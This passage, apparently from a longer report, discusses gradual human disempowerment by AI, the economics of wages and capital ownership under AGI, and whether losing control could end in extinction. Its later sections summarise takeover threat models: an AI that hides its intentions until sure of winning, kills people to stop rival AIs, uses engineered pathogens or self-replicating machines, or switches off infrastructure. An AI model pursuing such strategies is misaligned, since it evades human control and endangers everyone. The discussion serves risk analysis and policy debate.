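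Suppose AI agents learn to use a computer as well as a competent office worker. They could make large technology companies even more powerful, because those companies already control the online shops, search engines and app stores that the agents would use. A government can prepare for this now, for instance by requiring platforms to admit agents from other companies, without knowing whether agents this capable will arrive in 2027 or 2035.

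Anticipating harm in this way has worked before. Researchers warned that algorithms trained on past decisions could discriminate against minorities, and they developed ways to detect and reduce the bias. The harm has so far been smaller than many of them feared, at least partly because of those warnings. But a warning that helps prevent harm can later look like a false alarm, which makes foresight difficult to judge.

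The planning horizon excludes a plan for 2700, because neither the machines nor the governments of that time would resemble today's. It is harder to say whether it excludes planning for AI that could transform society within a decade. Planners know something about such systems and the people who could change them if the same few companies build them with methods similar to today's, but very little if the systems depend on an unknown method.

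Limiting the planning horizon has a drawback when displacement is slow, because each step might look harmless while their combined effect falls beyond the horizon. A government could reduce this problem by checking every few years whether people could still reverse the steps already taken.

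## Whether people would keep income and power once AI does the work

Gradual disempowerment is the loss, in small, harmless-looking steps, of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI takes over the work these depend on. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that even obedient AI systems could cause it if people and organisations kept choosing whatever did the job better or more cheaply.

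### Why institutions serve people

Governments, markets and cultures serve people partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions need people to function. A king who let his peasants starve soon ran short of grain and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues think most people underestimate how much being needed protects them, because no society has ever lacked this protection.

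People provide most of the economy's supply and most of its demand. About 60 percent of American GDP pays for labour, and about 70 percent is consumer spending. Farmers, lorry drivers and baristas supply a customer's coffee because they want wages, and the customer pays for it with wages too. If AI did everyone's work, money would no longer go mainly to workers. They would have less to spend, so companies would have less reason to make what those people want.

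Earlier machines did not break this circle, because each one automated a narrow task, such as weaving or arithmetic, and left people to do the rest. AI might do the rest as well. Competition would push companies to replace workers with AI, as Hendrycks argues, and so would employment law. Employers have to pay people at least the minimum wage and provide safe working conditions, but they have few such obligations when they use AI. People may also stop learning a trade before AI can do it. A student who expects AI to do bookkeeping by the time she qualifies will study something else, and the resulting shortage of bookkeepers gives companies another reason to buy the AI.

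Culture has so far needed people to hold its beliefs and practise its customs. This limits how much harm an idea can do, since a sect that persuaded all its members to stop eating would die out with them. If AI systems came to write, recommend and read most of what circulates, an idea could keep spreading while ruining the people who held it.

Kulveit and colleagues give an early example. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a moody and occasionally hostile personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and these texts entered the training data of later models. Models from other companies would then imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. But Sydney became famous because people found it fascinating, so the example shows machines helping to spread an idea in a culture that still needs people.

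Governments matter most because they make the rules for everything else. They have needed their citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and the sociologist Charles Tilly argued that this need made states more responsive. A country that wanted skilled workers and a motivated army had reason to build schools and extend the vote. Even a dictator needs police officers to carry out his orders, and they may refuse to shoot at their neighbours. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies, and used AI for policing, administration and defence, would lose most of these reasons to keep its citizens content.

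Oil states are the closest real comparison. A government funded by oil needs less from its citizens and can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. Yet Norway has remained a democracy through half a century of oil wealth. It was already democratic when it found the oil, and it still depends on its workers and their taxes, so it is only a partial test of how a government would behave if it needed neither.

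### How one loss leads to another

A healthy institution can sometimes correct a failing one, as when a government regulates a market. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a failing institution can also weaken a healthy one. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its profits to shape laws and public attitudes. A company that replaces its workers with AI could spend part of the savings on lobbying against limits on AI, and then replace more workers.

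Replacing lost wages with government payments may also weaken people politically. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the government pays everyone a generous income, so that nobody is poor. People would then rely on the state for their income, and they would lose one source of influence over it because it would no longer depend on their taxes.

This outcome is an example of what Kulveit and colleagues call *relative disempowerment*, in which people may be richer than ever but decide less and less. They compare it to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America. These cultures have little influence over the states they live in, although their artists have better tools and larger audiences than before. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet basic needs, even though entertainment might be almost free. This could happen because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and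 energy or because nobody maintains the supply chains they rely on.

### An economy that trades without people

Absolute disempowerment is most likely if the economy can do without people as customers as well as workers. Critch and Krueger (2020) had already described such an economy in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. (David Krueger also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.) In their scenario, idealistic founders set up companies that run themselves, perhaps to make finance or supply chains more transparent. Other self-running companies move into mining, oil drilling and forestry. Eventually a mine sells ore to a smelter, the smelter sells metal to a factory, and the factory sells digging machines to the mine, and no person works for any of them or buys anything from them.

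People would then have no leverage in trade, since they could not withhold anything the companies wanted. Most people would have "no power to bid" for the survival of their own species. Nobody would be clearly responsible, because nobody would have built the machine economy as a whole. The companies might still coordinate to give people something like welfare and environmental protection, but they would need a reason other than what people produce. Critch and Krueger present this as a danger to avoid, without claiming that it is likely.

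Their scenario includes little about owners. Today, a mine's owners expect a share of its profits, which they spend on food, houses and holidays. As long as human owners collect the profits, the machine economy still has human customers, though perhaps very few. It could separate from people completely only if companies kept their profits instead of paying owners, and the owners either allowed this or could not prevent it.

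### A wage of fifty cents

How much people could earn alongside such machines depends on the machines' cost. Suppose a machine rents for $5 an hour. In that hour, it does as much cleaning as a person does in ten hours, or as much programming as a person does in a thousand. An employer can therefore replace an hour of human cleaning for $0.50 and an hour of human programming for half a cent. If the machine's work is just as good, no employer will pay a human cleaner more than $0.50 an hour.

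The wage does not fall to zero, because of *comparative advantage*, a principle described by the economist David Ricardo in 1817. The machine is better than people at both programming and cleaning, but its lead is smaller in cleaning, and it cannot program while it cleans. Ten hours of human cleaning free an hour of machine time, which is worth $5 to somebody, so people can sell cleaning. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin discuss the hope that this reasoning would apply even if people were like ants compared with AGI. An AGI would still have better uses for some of its time, so it might have a reason to trade with people.

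Comparative advantage guarantees that some trade is worthwhile at some price, but not that the price will cover a living. At $0.50 an hour, a person earns $5 in ten hours. Someone who needs $10 a day would have to work 20 hours or get the other $5 elsewhere. Savings of $36,500 would provide that $5 a day at a return of 5 percent a year. A person without savings would need money from relatives, a charity or the government.

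In practice, there might be no trade at all. If supervising a human cleaner costs $0.60 an hour, an employer won't hire one at any wage, and a legal minimum wage above $0.50 has the same effect. Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, describe a harsher case in which workers earn too little to eat properly and soon become too weak to work well. Employers then gain nothing by hiring them at the market wage, unless somebody else keeps them fed.

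### Whether living costs would fall too

The example assumes that living costs $10 a day. If labour were the only thing needed to make what people buy, then once machines did an hour of human work for $0.50, goods that took an hour to make would also sell for about $0.50. Someone who used to live on ten hours' work could still do so, because they would earn $5 and could buy the same goods with it. Living can cost that person $10 only if it requires something machines can't supply cheaply, such as land.

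Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, makes the optimistic case with a formal model. Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, assumes that AGI can do every kind of work if it has enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. In the long run, a person's wage can be no higher than

wage = A × α

where α is the computing power needed to replace an hour of that person's work, and A is the value of what one unit of computing power can produce. In the example above, if one hour of machine time is the unit, A is $5. α is 0.1 for cleaning and 0.001 for programming, so a person who can do both earns more by cleaning.

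Restrepo shows that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AGI, provided that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. If they earned less, some of them could move to a zone without AGI, produce for one another as before, and earn their old wages. This option sets a minimum for what the rest of the economy has to pay workers. Restrepo acknowledges that the argument fails if people in the zone also need farmland, because they would have to compete for it with the AGI economy.

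Korinek and Stiglitz study a case in which the supply of machines that do people's work can grow but the supply of land can't. As the number of machines grows, demand for land pushes up its price. Real wages fall and landowners take the gains. Workers could lose even if their wages bought as many manufactured goods as before, because richer people would outbid them for homes near the city centre, leaving them with longer commutes.

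Restrepo expects AGI to help expand the supply of land and energy, which would limit the damage. He adds that even if wages fell, wages and rents together would still rise, and that "we own these other factors just as we own labor." But everyone is born able to work, whereas many people own no land, and tenants gain nothing when higher rents offset lower wages in the national total.

The total can also hide large losses for particular workers. If a shortage of computing power holds automation back, workers have time to move to other tasks, and wages change smoothly. If computing power is plentiful and companies are only waiting for better software, Restrepo expects sudden changes. A job can disappear as soon as the software works, and workers who can't move to another task take an immediate pay cut.

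People might keep some jobs. Restrepo calls work a *bottleneck* if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it, as with energy and food. He calls it *supplementary* if growth can continue without more of it, and suggests crafts, hospitality and live performance as examples. AGI would eventually do all the bottleneck work, perhaps alongside people, but some supplementary work might never be worth the computing power needed to automate it. In Fortune's (2026) summary, most of what people do for a living isn't important enough to replace.

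Comparative advantage probably would not reserve even a few essential jobs for people. Suppose only people grew food. The food supply would stay fixed while the output of everything else multiplied, and the shortage of food would hold back the whole economy. Using machines on farms would soon be worth more than using them anywhere else.

Supplementary jobs could be pleasant, but they would give workers little power. Restrepo writes that if half of all workers stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in the AGI world "we would not be missed." Kulveit and colleagues fear that people would lose influence if the economy no longer needed their work. Someone who accepts Restrepo's optimistic result about wages can still share that fear.

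Labour's share of income would also shrink towards zero. If wages total $60 in an economy of $100, and the economy grows to $10,000 while wages stay the same, labour's share falls from 60 percent to 0.6 percent. In Restrepo's model, almost all the rest goes to the owners of computing power.

### Owning the machines

People could live very well on small wages if they owned some of the machines. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton's interviewer, ask who the owners would be. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that because the rich save more and earn higher returns, wealth becomes more concentrated with each generation unless taxes or shocks such as wars interrupt the process.

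They think Piketty was wrong about the past because capital needed workers. Hammers lose value when there aren't enough hands to use them, so as the rich accumulated capital, their returns fell and wages rose. Robots that need no human hands would remove this correction. Capital's share of income, historically between 20 and 40 percent in developed countries, could then approach 100 percent, and almost everyone's income would depend on how much capital they owned.

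That ownership is already very unequal. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything.

| In the United States | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| Income before redistribution | 0.42 |
| Wealth | 0.75 |
| Shares in public companies | above 0.9 |

About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. Housing makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of the population, and an ordinary family house contributes nothing to making chips or robots. Many of the companies likely to gain most from AI are private, so small investors can't easily buy shares in them.

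Trammell and Patel expect a similar problem between countries. Poor countries have been catching up with rich ones by importing machines for their plentiful workers to use. If workers are no longer needed, poor countries lose this advantage. Natural resources would not make up for the loss, because they account for only about 5 percent of the world's income, and foreigners own many of the resources in poor countries.

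The forecast depends on many assumptions. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht, 2026) lists several, including how easily machines can replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and who ends up paying a tax. The forecast also depends on whether rich families keep saving for generations. Heirs have often squandered fortunes, but Trammell and Patel expect this to become rarer as families put their money in trusts that descendants can't spend quickly.

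Governments could also spread ownership, as Social Europe's *How to Control the Increase of Income Inequality Due to New Technologies?* (2025) recommends. Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and distributing the returns to everyone. This would be easier to do early, while voters still have bargaining power because their work is needed.

### Voting for a share

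There would be enough money for everyone. If an economy of $30 trillion a year, roughly the size of America's, stopped growing and 90 percent of its income went to capital, a 20 percent tax on capital income would provide about $15,900 a year for each of 340 million people. If the economy were ten times as large, the same tax would provide about $159,000 each.

Korinek and Stiglitz argue that such transfers can be efficient as well as fair. If people could have bought insurance before they knew whether they would be workers or inventors, they would have insured themselves against a fall in the value of their labour, and the inventors would now be paying the workers. Nobody sells such insurance, so the transfers have to be made through taxes. They add that if people get meaning as well as money from their work, subsidising jobs may be better than handing out cash, though many retired people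 seem to find meaning without a job.

Trammell and Patel think a democracy would find redistribution easier than it does today. High taxes could no longer discourage hard work if nobody's work mattered much, and voters tend to consider inherited wealth less deserved than earnings.

Korinek and Stiglitz favour taxing land and other things that nobody can make more of, because the owners can't respond by producing less. Trammell and Patel reply that a tax on natural resources can't raise more than those resources earn, which is currently about 5 percent of income. The tax will raise much more if land becomes the main limit on growth, but workers might need the money long before then.

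Capital, unlike land, can move abroad. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which raises its taxes. If the investor earns 5 percent a year and puts all new investment in the other country, after about a decade the investor will have twice as much capital there as in the country that raised taxes. At a return of 100 percent, this takes no more than a year. They conclude that countries would have to tax capital together. A country that refused might attract so much capital, and grow so fast, that the others would no longer be able to punish it.

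Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, also expect the tax burden to move away from labour as demand for workers falls. Taxes on what people consume could become inadequate too if AGI systems used a growing share of the economy's resources. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, they treat taxing such systems as a harvesting problem. A forester who cuts more timber this year has fewer trees growing next year, so the right amount to cut depends on how much the forester values the future. Korinek and Lockwood find that the right tax rate on AGI also depends on how much the future is valued.

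Pensioners show that people can keep an income without being useful to the economy. Few work and none serve in the military, yet most rich democracies pay them pensions and treat their illnesses. However, pensioners have allies among younger workers, who expect to grow old. If nearly everyone lived on transfers, the people paying for them would be a small group of owners who never expected to need that support.

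### Who would enforce the rules

Shares and votes are worth something only if somebody enforces the rights that come with them. A shareholder receives a dividend because registries record who owns what, courts hear complaints, and police carry out the courts' decisions. AI systems could take over much of this work. If the law also became too complicated for people to understand without AI, citizens would have trouble even noticing that they had lost a right.

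The technology analyst Ben Thompson thinks Trammell and Patel contradict themselves by assuming that AI will do everything while property law stays the same. According to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*, he finds an AI catastrophe more likely than a world of people hoarding capital. But the two assumptions are compatible if AI remains obedient, because obedient systems could protect property very effectively, especially that of whoever gives them orders. Everyone else would have to rely on the goodwill of the people giving orders, or on laws that still bound those people.

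Thompson also points out that when machines replaced farm workers, people created new kinds of valuable work. This is a good reason to doubt that AI will ever replace all labour, but it is no objection to the economists' models, because the economists assume from the start that AI can do the new work too. In *Dos Capital*, Mowshowitz complains that key assumptions in such debates often go unstated. The assumption of secure property matters a great deal here, because Restrepo's workers receive wages and his investors receive returns in a market where nobody simply takes what they want.

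Owners may also lose power even where the law protects their property. Kulveit and colleagues cite an essay by Millidge on England's landed aristocracy, which entered the Industrial Revolution in a very strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Many aristocrats stayed rich, so their disempowerment was relative. Their example suggests that a family with a few AI shares might live comfortably for generations while gradually losing influence.

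Votes could lose their force in a similar way. One theory holds that democracy spread because industrial workers had real economic power and could easily organise. If this is right, democracy might not last once workers lose that power. Trammell and Patel answer that power can also come from the ability to destroy. AI may allow more people to cause great damage, for instance with engineered viruses. They hope societies can find a way to give ordinary people enough power to demand a say in the laws, but not enough to devastate the world. They compare this to people taking up the gym when their jobs no longer kept them fit.

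They don't explain what the political equivalent of a gym would be. A threat strong enough to restrain a government with an AI-run army would probably be too dangerous to give to millions of people, any one of whom might carry it out. The theory is also open to doubt, since democracies have extended the vote to many people who had no power to stop production.

Kulveit and colleagues propose less drastic measures. Governments could track how much of GDP goes to AI, how many major corporate decisions AI makes, and how complicated laws have become. They could require human oversight of critical decisions and tax AI revenue to support people. Individuals could have AI delegates that represent their interests in negotiations too fast or complex for them to follow.

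They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because competition between companies and between countries would weaken them. They write that nobody has a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process, though they believe it is still possible to intervene.

### How far the economy is from this point

All these arguments depend on AI being able to replace nearly all human labour, and the economy as a whole shows little sign of this. Labour's share of American GDP has stayed near 60 percent for more than a century, through the spread of electricity and computers. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital has been a poor substitute for labour in the United States. They also note that inventors still mostly try to save labour, which suggests that the economy is short of labour. But the studies date from 1961 to 2017, so they don't cover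 the AI of the 2020s.

Restrepo's figures suggest that the world's computers still have far less computing power than its human brains. He puts the computers' total capacity at about 10^21 operations per second, based on an estimate from 2023. He puts the capacity of one human brain at between 10^16 and 10^18. On these numbers, 8 billion brains have between 80,000 and 8 million times the capacity of all the computers. If computing power doubled every year, it would catch up in 16 to 23 years. This is a rough guide, because a computer may need far more or far less calculation than a brain to do the same job.

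Wages could be good even when the danger is near. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model in which wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. While some essential tasks still need people, cheap machine work raises the value of those tasks and the pay of the people who can do them. Their pay falls when machines can do those tasks too. A government would therefore get an earlier warning by counting the essential tasks that still need people than by waiting for wages to fall.

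## Whether losing control would end in human extinction

People could lose their incomes and all influence over their governments and still survive. For humanity to go extinct, every group of people on Earth would have to die or stop having children, including the staff of Antarctic research stations and farmers who have never used a computer. Many people who write about AI assume, without arguing for it, that extinction would follow once AI held power. One respondent to an expert survey by Imagining the Digital Future, who had worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, wrote that extinction could come quickly, through a rogue AI, or more gradually. These need different evidence, because a machine economy could cause extinction by slowly ruining the planet, without AI having to defeat people in a war.

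### The argument that everyone would die suddenly

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the best-known case for sudden extinction in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, and Soares is its president. According to Hiscott's *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they think losing control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI.

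MIRI's *The Problem*, from the same year, explains why losing control would kill people. It compares a superintelligence with the chess program Stockfish, which captures its opponent's pieces because this helps it win, not because it dislikes the opponent. A misaligned superintelligence could harm people without hating them, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more energy, more material and fewer people able to interfere.

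People need air, water, food and sunlight, and an AI could use all of these for something else. It might also kill people to stop them from building a second superintelligence with different goals. Even an AI that people could not threaten might kill them as a side effect, by building self-replicating machines whose heat and waste made the Earth uninhabitable. MIRI thinks this could take only a few months. Once such machines could mine, manufacture and make repairs without human help, the AI would no longer need people.

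MIRI expects the AI to win any conflict because it would think much faster than humans. At ten thousand times human speed, it would do about two hundred years of thinking every week. MIRI grants that experiments and construction can't speed up as much as thought, so it expects the AI to concentrate on very small machines or engineered organisms, which it could test and multiply quickly. MIRI also expects the AI to hide its intentions until it was sure of winning.

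MIRI doesn't claim to know what the AI's goal would be, but argues that most possible goals would be bad for people, just as most lottery tickets lose. However, developers train AI on human writing and discard models that behave badly, so goals that suit people should come up more often than they would in a random draw. MIRI answers that training rewards behaviour that looks right, but the goals behind it may be different. For example, evolution favoured people who ate well, and they ended up with a taste for sugar and fat, which served them well until people invented junk food. Soares also cited evolution when the host of the podcast Clearer Thinking asked why the helpfulness of ChatGPT and Claude shouldn't give people hope.

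Evolution's record with humans is mixed, however. Most parents still love their children, though they have fewer of them than their ancestors did. The comparison shows that training can produce goals nobody intended, but it does not show that the intended goals would be lost entirely.

A Lawfare review of the book lists three questions that the book leaves open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman AI exists. The third matters because weaker systems may fail first, in ways that people survive and learn from. The attack on Hugging Face was a failure of this kind. MIRI replies that an AI too weak to take over is in a different situation from one that could, so good behaviour by the weaker AI is little evidence of how the stronger one would behave.

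### Vermeer's search for a way to kill everyone

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research organisation RAND, led a study of whether AI could kill everyone if it tried. He worked with an engineer and a mathematician, and they began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer recounts how they then tried to prove themselves wrong by examining nuclear war, pandemics and climate change.

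They judged that nuclear weapons would probably not cause human extinction, even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the farmland. Billions might die, but some people would survive.

Pandemics worried the team more. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. But the team thought engineered diseases could kill nearly everyone they reached, so the difficulty would be reaching isolated communities. The team also took deliberate heating of the planet seriously, since someone trying to make the Earth uninhabitable could heat it much more than ordinary pollution does.

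In each case, the AI would have to make extinction its objective, gain control of the physical systems involved, get people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep itself running after human society had collapsed. Vermeer concluded that extinction would be very hard to bring about, though not impossible.

MIRI would reject the first requirement, that an AI must intend to cause extinction. It argues that an AI could kill everyone without aiming to, as builders destroy the weeds on a construction site. If so, Vermeer's study covers only deliberate extinction and omits the most likely case. But if Vermeer is right that extinction requires intent, survivors of an unintended catastrophe would have a good chance, because nobody would be searching for the last few thousand people.

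The study also contains little about what an AI could do after taking power. Conquerors rarely need to kill most of the people they conquer. In May 1940, the Netherlands, a country of about nine million people, surrendered after German bombs killed roughly a thousand people in Rotterdam. An AI that won in a similar way could take centuries to kill everyone else, with no army left to stop it. The survivors Vermeer describes could rebuild only if the AI let them. But under this argument the AI's motives matter more, because an AI already in control would have less reason to fear people and so less reason to kill them.

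### Whether machines could manage alone

Vermeer's fourth requirement is the easiest to study, because it depends on mines, factories and robots that exist today. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a debate about when AI will become *self-sufficient*, between Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has long covered robots. Cotra counts AI systems as self-sufficient if, after a plague killed everyone, they could keep the power stations running, mine quartz, turn it into silicon, make new chips and keep growing in number. She thinks AI would have to be self-sufficient before it could cause full human extinction.

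Lee thinks this is very far off. Robots can walk and dance, but they struggle to pick up an object without crushing it. A robot whose elbow motor fails after a week isn't much use, whereas a human body can work for decades and heals when cut. Much of the knowledge industry depends on isn't in any textbook. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and manuals behind, Lee suspects the rest of humanity might take decades to restart production.

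Cotra replies that software holds robots back more than their bodies do, and that software is improving quickly. She says companies will train AI to do the work of chip makers because demand for chips is outrunning supply. Even without such training, she argues, AI might learn as people do, from books and by trial and error. It might also bypass robots by designing tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI will more likely than not arrive within ten years, while Lee's central guess is fifty.

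Until then, an AI that killed everyone would itself soon stop working. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, describes this as a possible murder-suicide rather than a route to lasting power. An AI that planned well would therefore keep people alive for as long as it depended on them. But an AI might misjudge what it needed, or pursue a goal that didn't require it to survive, and then humanity would go extinct without anything replacing it.

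The AI might also need very few people. Cotra asks whether it could manage with a few thousand people wearing cameras and earpieces so that it could tell them what to do. Lee thinks the AI would need far more, perhaps tens of millions, because a mine in Chile needs somebody in Chile for the one percent of the job that robots can't do. But even 50 million people would be only about 0.6 percent of humanity.

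People may come to depend on AI. In *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, the biophysicist Gregory Stock imagines how AI could use this to destroy humanity, though he doesn't expect it to. The AI would wait a hundred years while people let it run their transport, factories, trade and homes, then switch itself off everywhere at once. Most people in cities would soon run out of food. But around a billion people lived without electricity in 1800, so some farmers and hunters would probably survive this too, unless the AI returned to kill them.

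### Waste heat

AI could also cause human extinction more slowly, without attacking anyone. People can survive only within a narrow range of temperatures, and they need oxygen, clean water and a steady supply of food. Machines need none of these, although they must get rid of heat. If AI ran the economy and nobody could make it preserve the conditions people need, economic growth alone might destroy those conditions.

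Heat is the easiest case to calculate. Almost all the energy that people or machines use ends up as heat, whether it comes from coal or a nuclear reactor. In *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024), the astrophysicists Amedeo Balbi and Manasvi Lingam calculate how this heat would affect an Earth-like planet if energy use kept growing. They were mainly interested in how long technological civilisations on other planets might last.

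In 2022, the world used about 180,000 terawatt-hours of energy. Averaged over the year and the Earth's surface, this is about 0.04 watts per square metre. The Earth absorbs about 238 watts of sunlight per square metre, almost 6,000 times as much. Even the extra warming from greenhouse gases, at 2.7 watts per square metre, is nearly seventy times as large as the heat from this energy use.

A planet keeps a steady temperature by radiating away as much energy as it takes in, and what it radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature. Extra heat of Q watts per square metre therefore warms the surface by

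ΔT = T₀ × [(1 + Q/238)^(1/4) − 1]

where T₀ is the present average temperature of 288 kelvins, or about 15°C. If energy use grows by a fraction a every year, waste heat reaches Q after

t = ln(Q/0.04) / ln(1 + a)

years. Balbi and Lingam adopt two thresholds for dangerous warming, about 6°C and about 42°C. They also discuss 12°C, a limit that earlier researchers proposed because of heat stress. Their figures give these times:

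| Warming | Waste heat needed (W/m²) | Years at 2% growth | Years at 10% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6°C | 20 | 315 | 65 |
| 12°C | 42 | 350 | 73 |
| 42°C | 172 | 420 | 88 |

In one set of simulations, rapid warming of about 6°C made global biodiversity collapse because species depend on one another. At 12°C, large parts of the Earth would be too hot for humans and most other mammals, though people might still live near the poles or in cooled buildings if they had enough energy and food. Only at 42°C, when the planet could start losing its water to space, does extinction come close to being guaranteed. If waste heat grew by 2 percent a year, it would equal absorbed sunlight after about 440 years, or after 91 years at 10 percent.

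Energy use has grown by about 2 percent a year since the Industrial Revolution, so the slower case doesn't require AI. The faster case describes an economy in which machines build machines. China's economy grew at nearly 10 percent a year for three decades, but worldwide energy use would have to grow that fast for six decades to warm the planet by 6°C.

That much warming requires about 510 times as much waste heat as today, or nine doublings. At 10 percent annual growth, each doubling takes a little over seven years. For MIRI's forecast of a few months to come true through heat alone, the machines' energy use would have to double every few weeks, even if they started with the whole world's present energy supply. No industry has ever grown that fast, but bacteria can double in less than an hour, which is why MIRI's argument relies so heavily on small machines that copy themselves.

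Better efficiency would delay the problem without solving it. If machines produced a tenth as much heat for the same work, the delay would be about 116 years at 2 percent growth and 24 years at 10 percent. Solar power adds less heat because most of the energy it uses would have warmed the Earth anyway. Balbi and Lingam calculate that it adds at most about 30 percent as much heat as the same amount of nuclear or fossil energy. But solar panels take up land, and if they covered the whole planet, people would starve for lack of farmland whatever the temperature was.

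Balbi and Lingam also consider blocking some sunlight, with particles in the air or shades in space, and moving industry off the Earth. Stock thinks AI would prefer space anyway, because it does best in a cold vacuum and has no use for a wet planet. He makes this sound too easy, since a machine in a vacuum has no air or water to carry away its heat and has to radiate it. Space does have far more room and sunlight than the Earth, but any AI would start here, and it might do most of the damage before it had built much elsewhere.

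Governments could limit energy use. Heat is easy to measure and affects everyone, so they would have plenty of warning. At 2 percent growth, about 92 years would pass between the first degree of warming from waste heat and the sixth. At 10 percent growth, they would have 19 years, which is still several parliamentary terms. Waste heat is therefore unlikely to kill humanity while people can still make and enforce rules. It becomes a serious danger if people have already lost control to something that doesn't care whether they live.

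### Falling birth rates

Humanity could also shrink because people have too few children. A population without migration needs about 2.1 children per woman to replace itself, and most people now live in countries below that level. In *After the Spike* (2025), the economists Dean Spears and Michael Geruso project that the world's population will peak at around 10 billion in the 2080s and then fall. In 2023, Spears calculated that if women everywhere had about 1.66 children on average, the American rate at the time, fewer than two billion people would be left some 300 years after the peak.

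Nothing in this arithmetic would stop the fall. Spears and Geruso point out that lifetime births per woman have never risen back above two after falling below 1.9 in any country with good records. But the projection describes what would happen if present behaviour lasted ten generations, and nobody in 1725 could have guessed how many children people would have today.

AI did not start the decline in birth rates. The world average was about five children per woman in the 1960s and is now a little above two. Japan has been below the replacement level since the 1970s, decades before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Birth rates have also fallen in both rich and poor countries, under very different governments and religions, which makes any single recent cause unlikely.

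AI could still speed up the decline. Subhash Kak, a computer scientist at Oklahoma State University, told the press in 2025 that the world's population could collapse to 100 million by 2300 or 2380. He reasoned that AI would take most jobs and that people would not want children who were likely to be unemployed. He attributed the number to demographers he didn't name and presented no model of how unemployment would reduce the population to that size.

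His number would require the population to fall from 10 billion in the 2080s to 100 million in 2300, a hundredfold drop in about seven generations. Women worldwide would have to average about 1.1 children each for two centuries. This is not absurd, because South Korea's rate is already below one. But rates would have to fall that low in Nigeria and Pakistan as well, and remain low until 2300.

Kak's mechanism is plausible, since American births fell during the recession that began in 2007 and have not recovered. AI companions might also make some people less likely to look for a partner. But people with a secure income and no job would have more time for children, and household robots could take over much of the tiring work. Generative AI is too new for birth statistics to show which effect is stronger.

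Even if Kak were right, 100 million people is about as many as lived on Earth 2,500 years ago, and they were in no danger of dying out. Groups with large families would also make up a growing share of a shrinking population, just as a fast-growing population of machines would overtake a slower-growing one. The Amish in North America number about 400,000 and have been doubling roughly every twenty years. At that rate they would outnumber the world's present population in less than three centuries. They probably won't, because land would run short and people from large families often have small families themselves. But low birth rates could cause extinction only if every such group gave up its way of life.

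### Reasons an AI might keep people alive

As long as AI depends on people, it has a practical reason to keep them. Stock thinks this dependence could last. People already build data centres and power stations for AI, mine rare minerals for its chips and compete to make it more powerful, and they do this work cheaply. He asks why any superintelligence would want to get rid of such good servants.

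In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would find better alternatives to people, who would only slow it down when it built a power station or designed an experiment. If it wanted a variety of opinions, it could create minds that differed from one another more than people do and used less energy. MIRI argues that comparative advantage wouldn't protect people, because it shows only that trading is better than not trading. A much stronger party might gain even more by taking what it wants. After people got cars, they turned many of their horses into glue instead of continuing to trade with them.

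The example is less bleak than MIRI intends. About 60 million horses are still alive, mostly because people are fond of them or enjoy riding them. In rich countries, horses lost nearly all their economic value but survived in smaller numbers because their owners cared about them a little.

Even a little concern for people might be enough for an AI to spare them, because doing so could take very few resources. The Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI that could build throughout the solar system would give up almost nothing by leaving the Earth alone. It would give up more at the beginning, when it had no other planet to use, and an AI racing against rivals might not be willing to wait. An AI without rivals could easily accept a few decades' delay.

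Even if sparing humanity would take few of an AI's resources, the AI would do it only if it wanted to at least slightly. A billionaire doesn't give a stranger a dollar just because he would never miss it. In *Resources for Chapter 5*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that AI is unlikely to care about people even a small amount. Their claim has to be this strong, because an AI that gave people's survival even a millionth of the weight it gave its other goals might leave them one planet. Developers who only partly succeeded in making an AI care about people might therefore still prevent extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares expect developers to fail more completely than that, and no experiment on a system too weak to take over can show whether they are right.

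Stock mentions two other motives for keeping people alive. An AI might be curious about the species that made it, or might keep people as insurance against a crisis it had not foreseen. A careful planner avoids destroying things it can't rebuild, and nobody knows how to rebuild a human society from records. Both motives would apply even to an AI with no sympathy for people. However, keeping a few thousand people alive might satisfy its curiosity as well as keeping all eight billion would.

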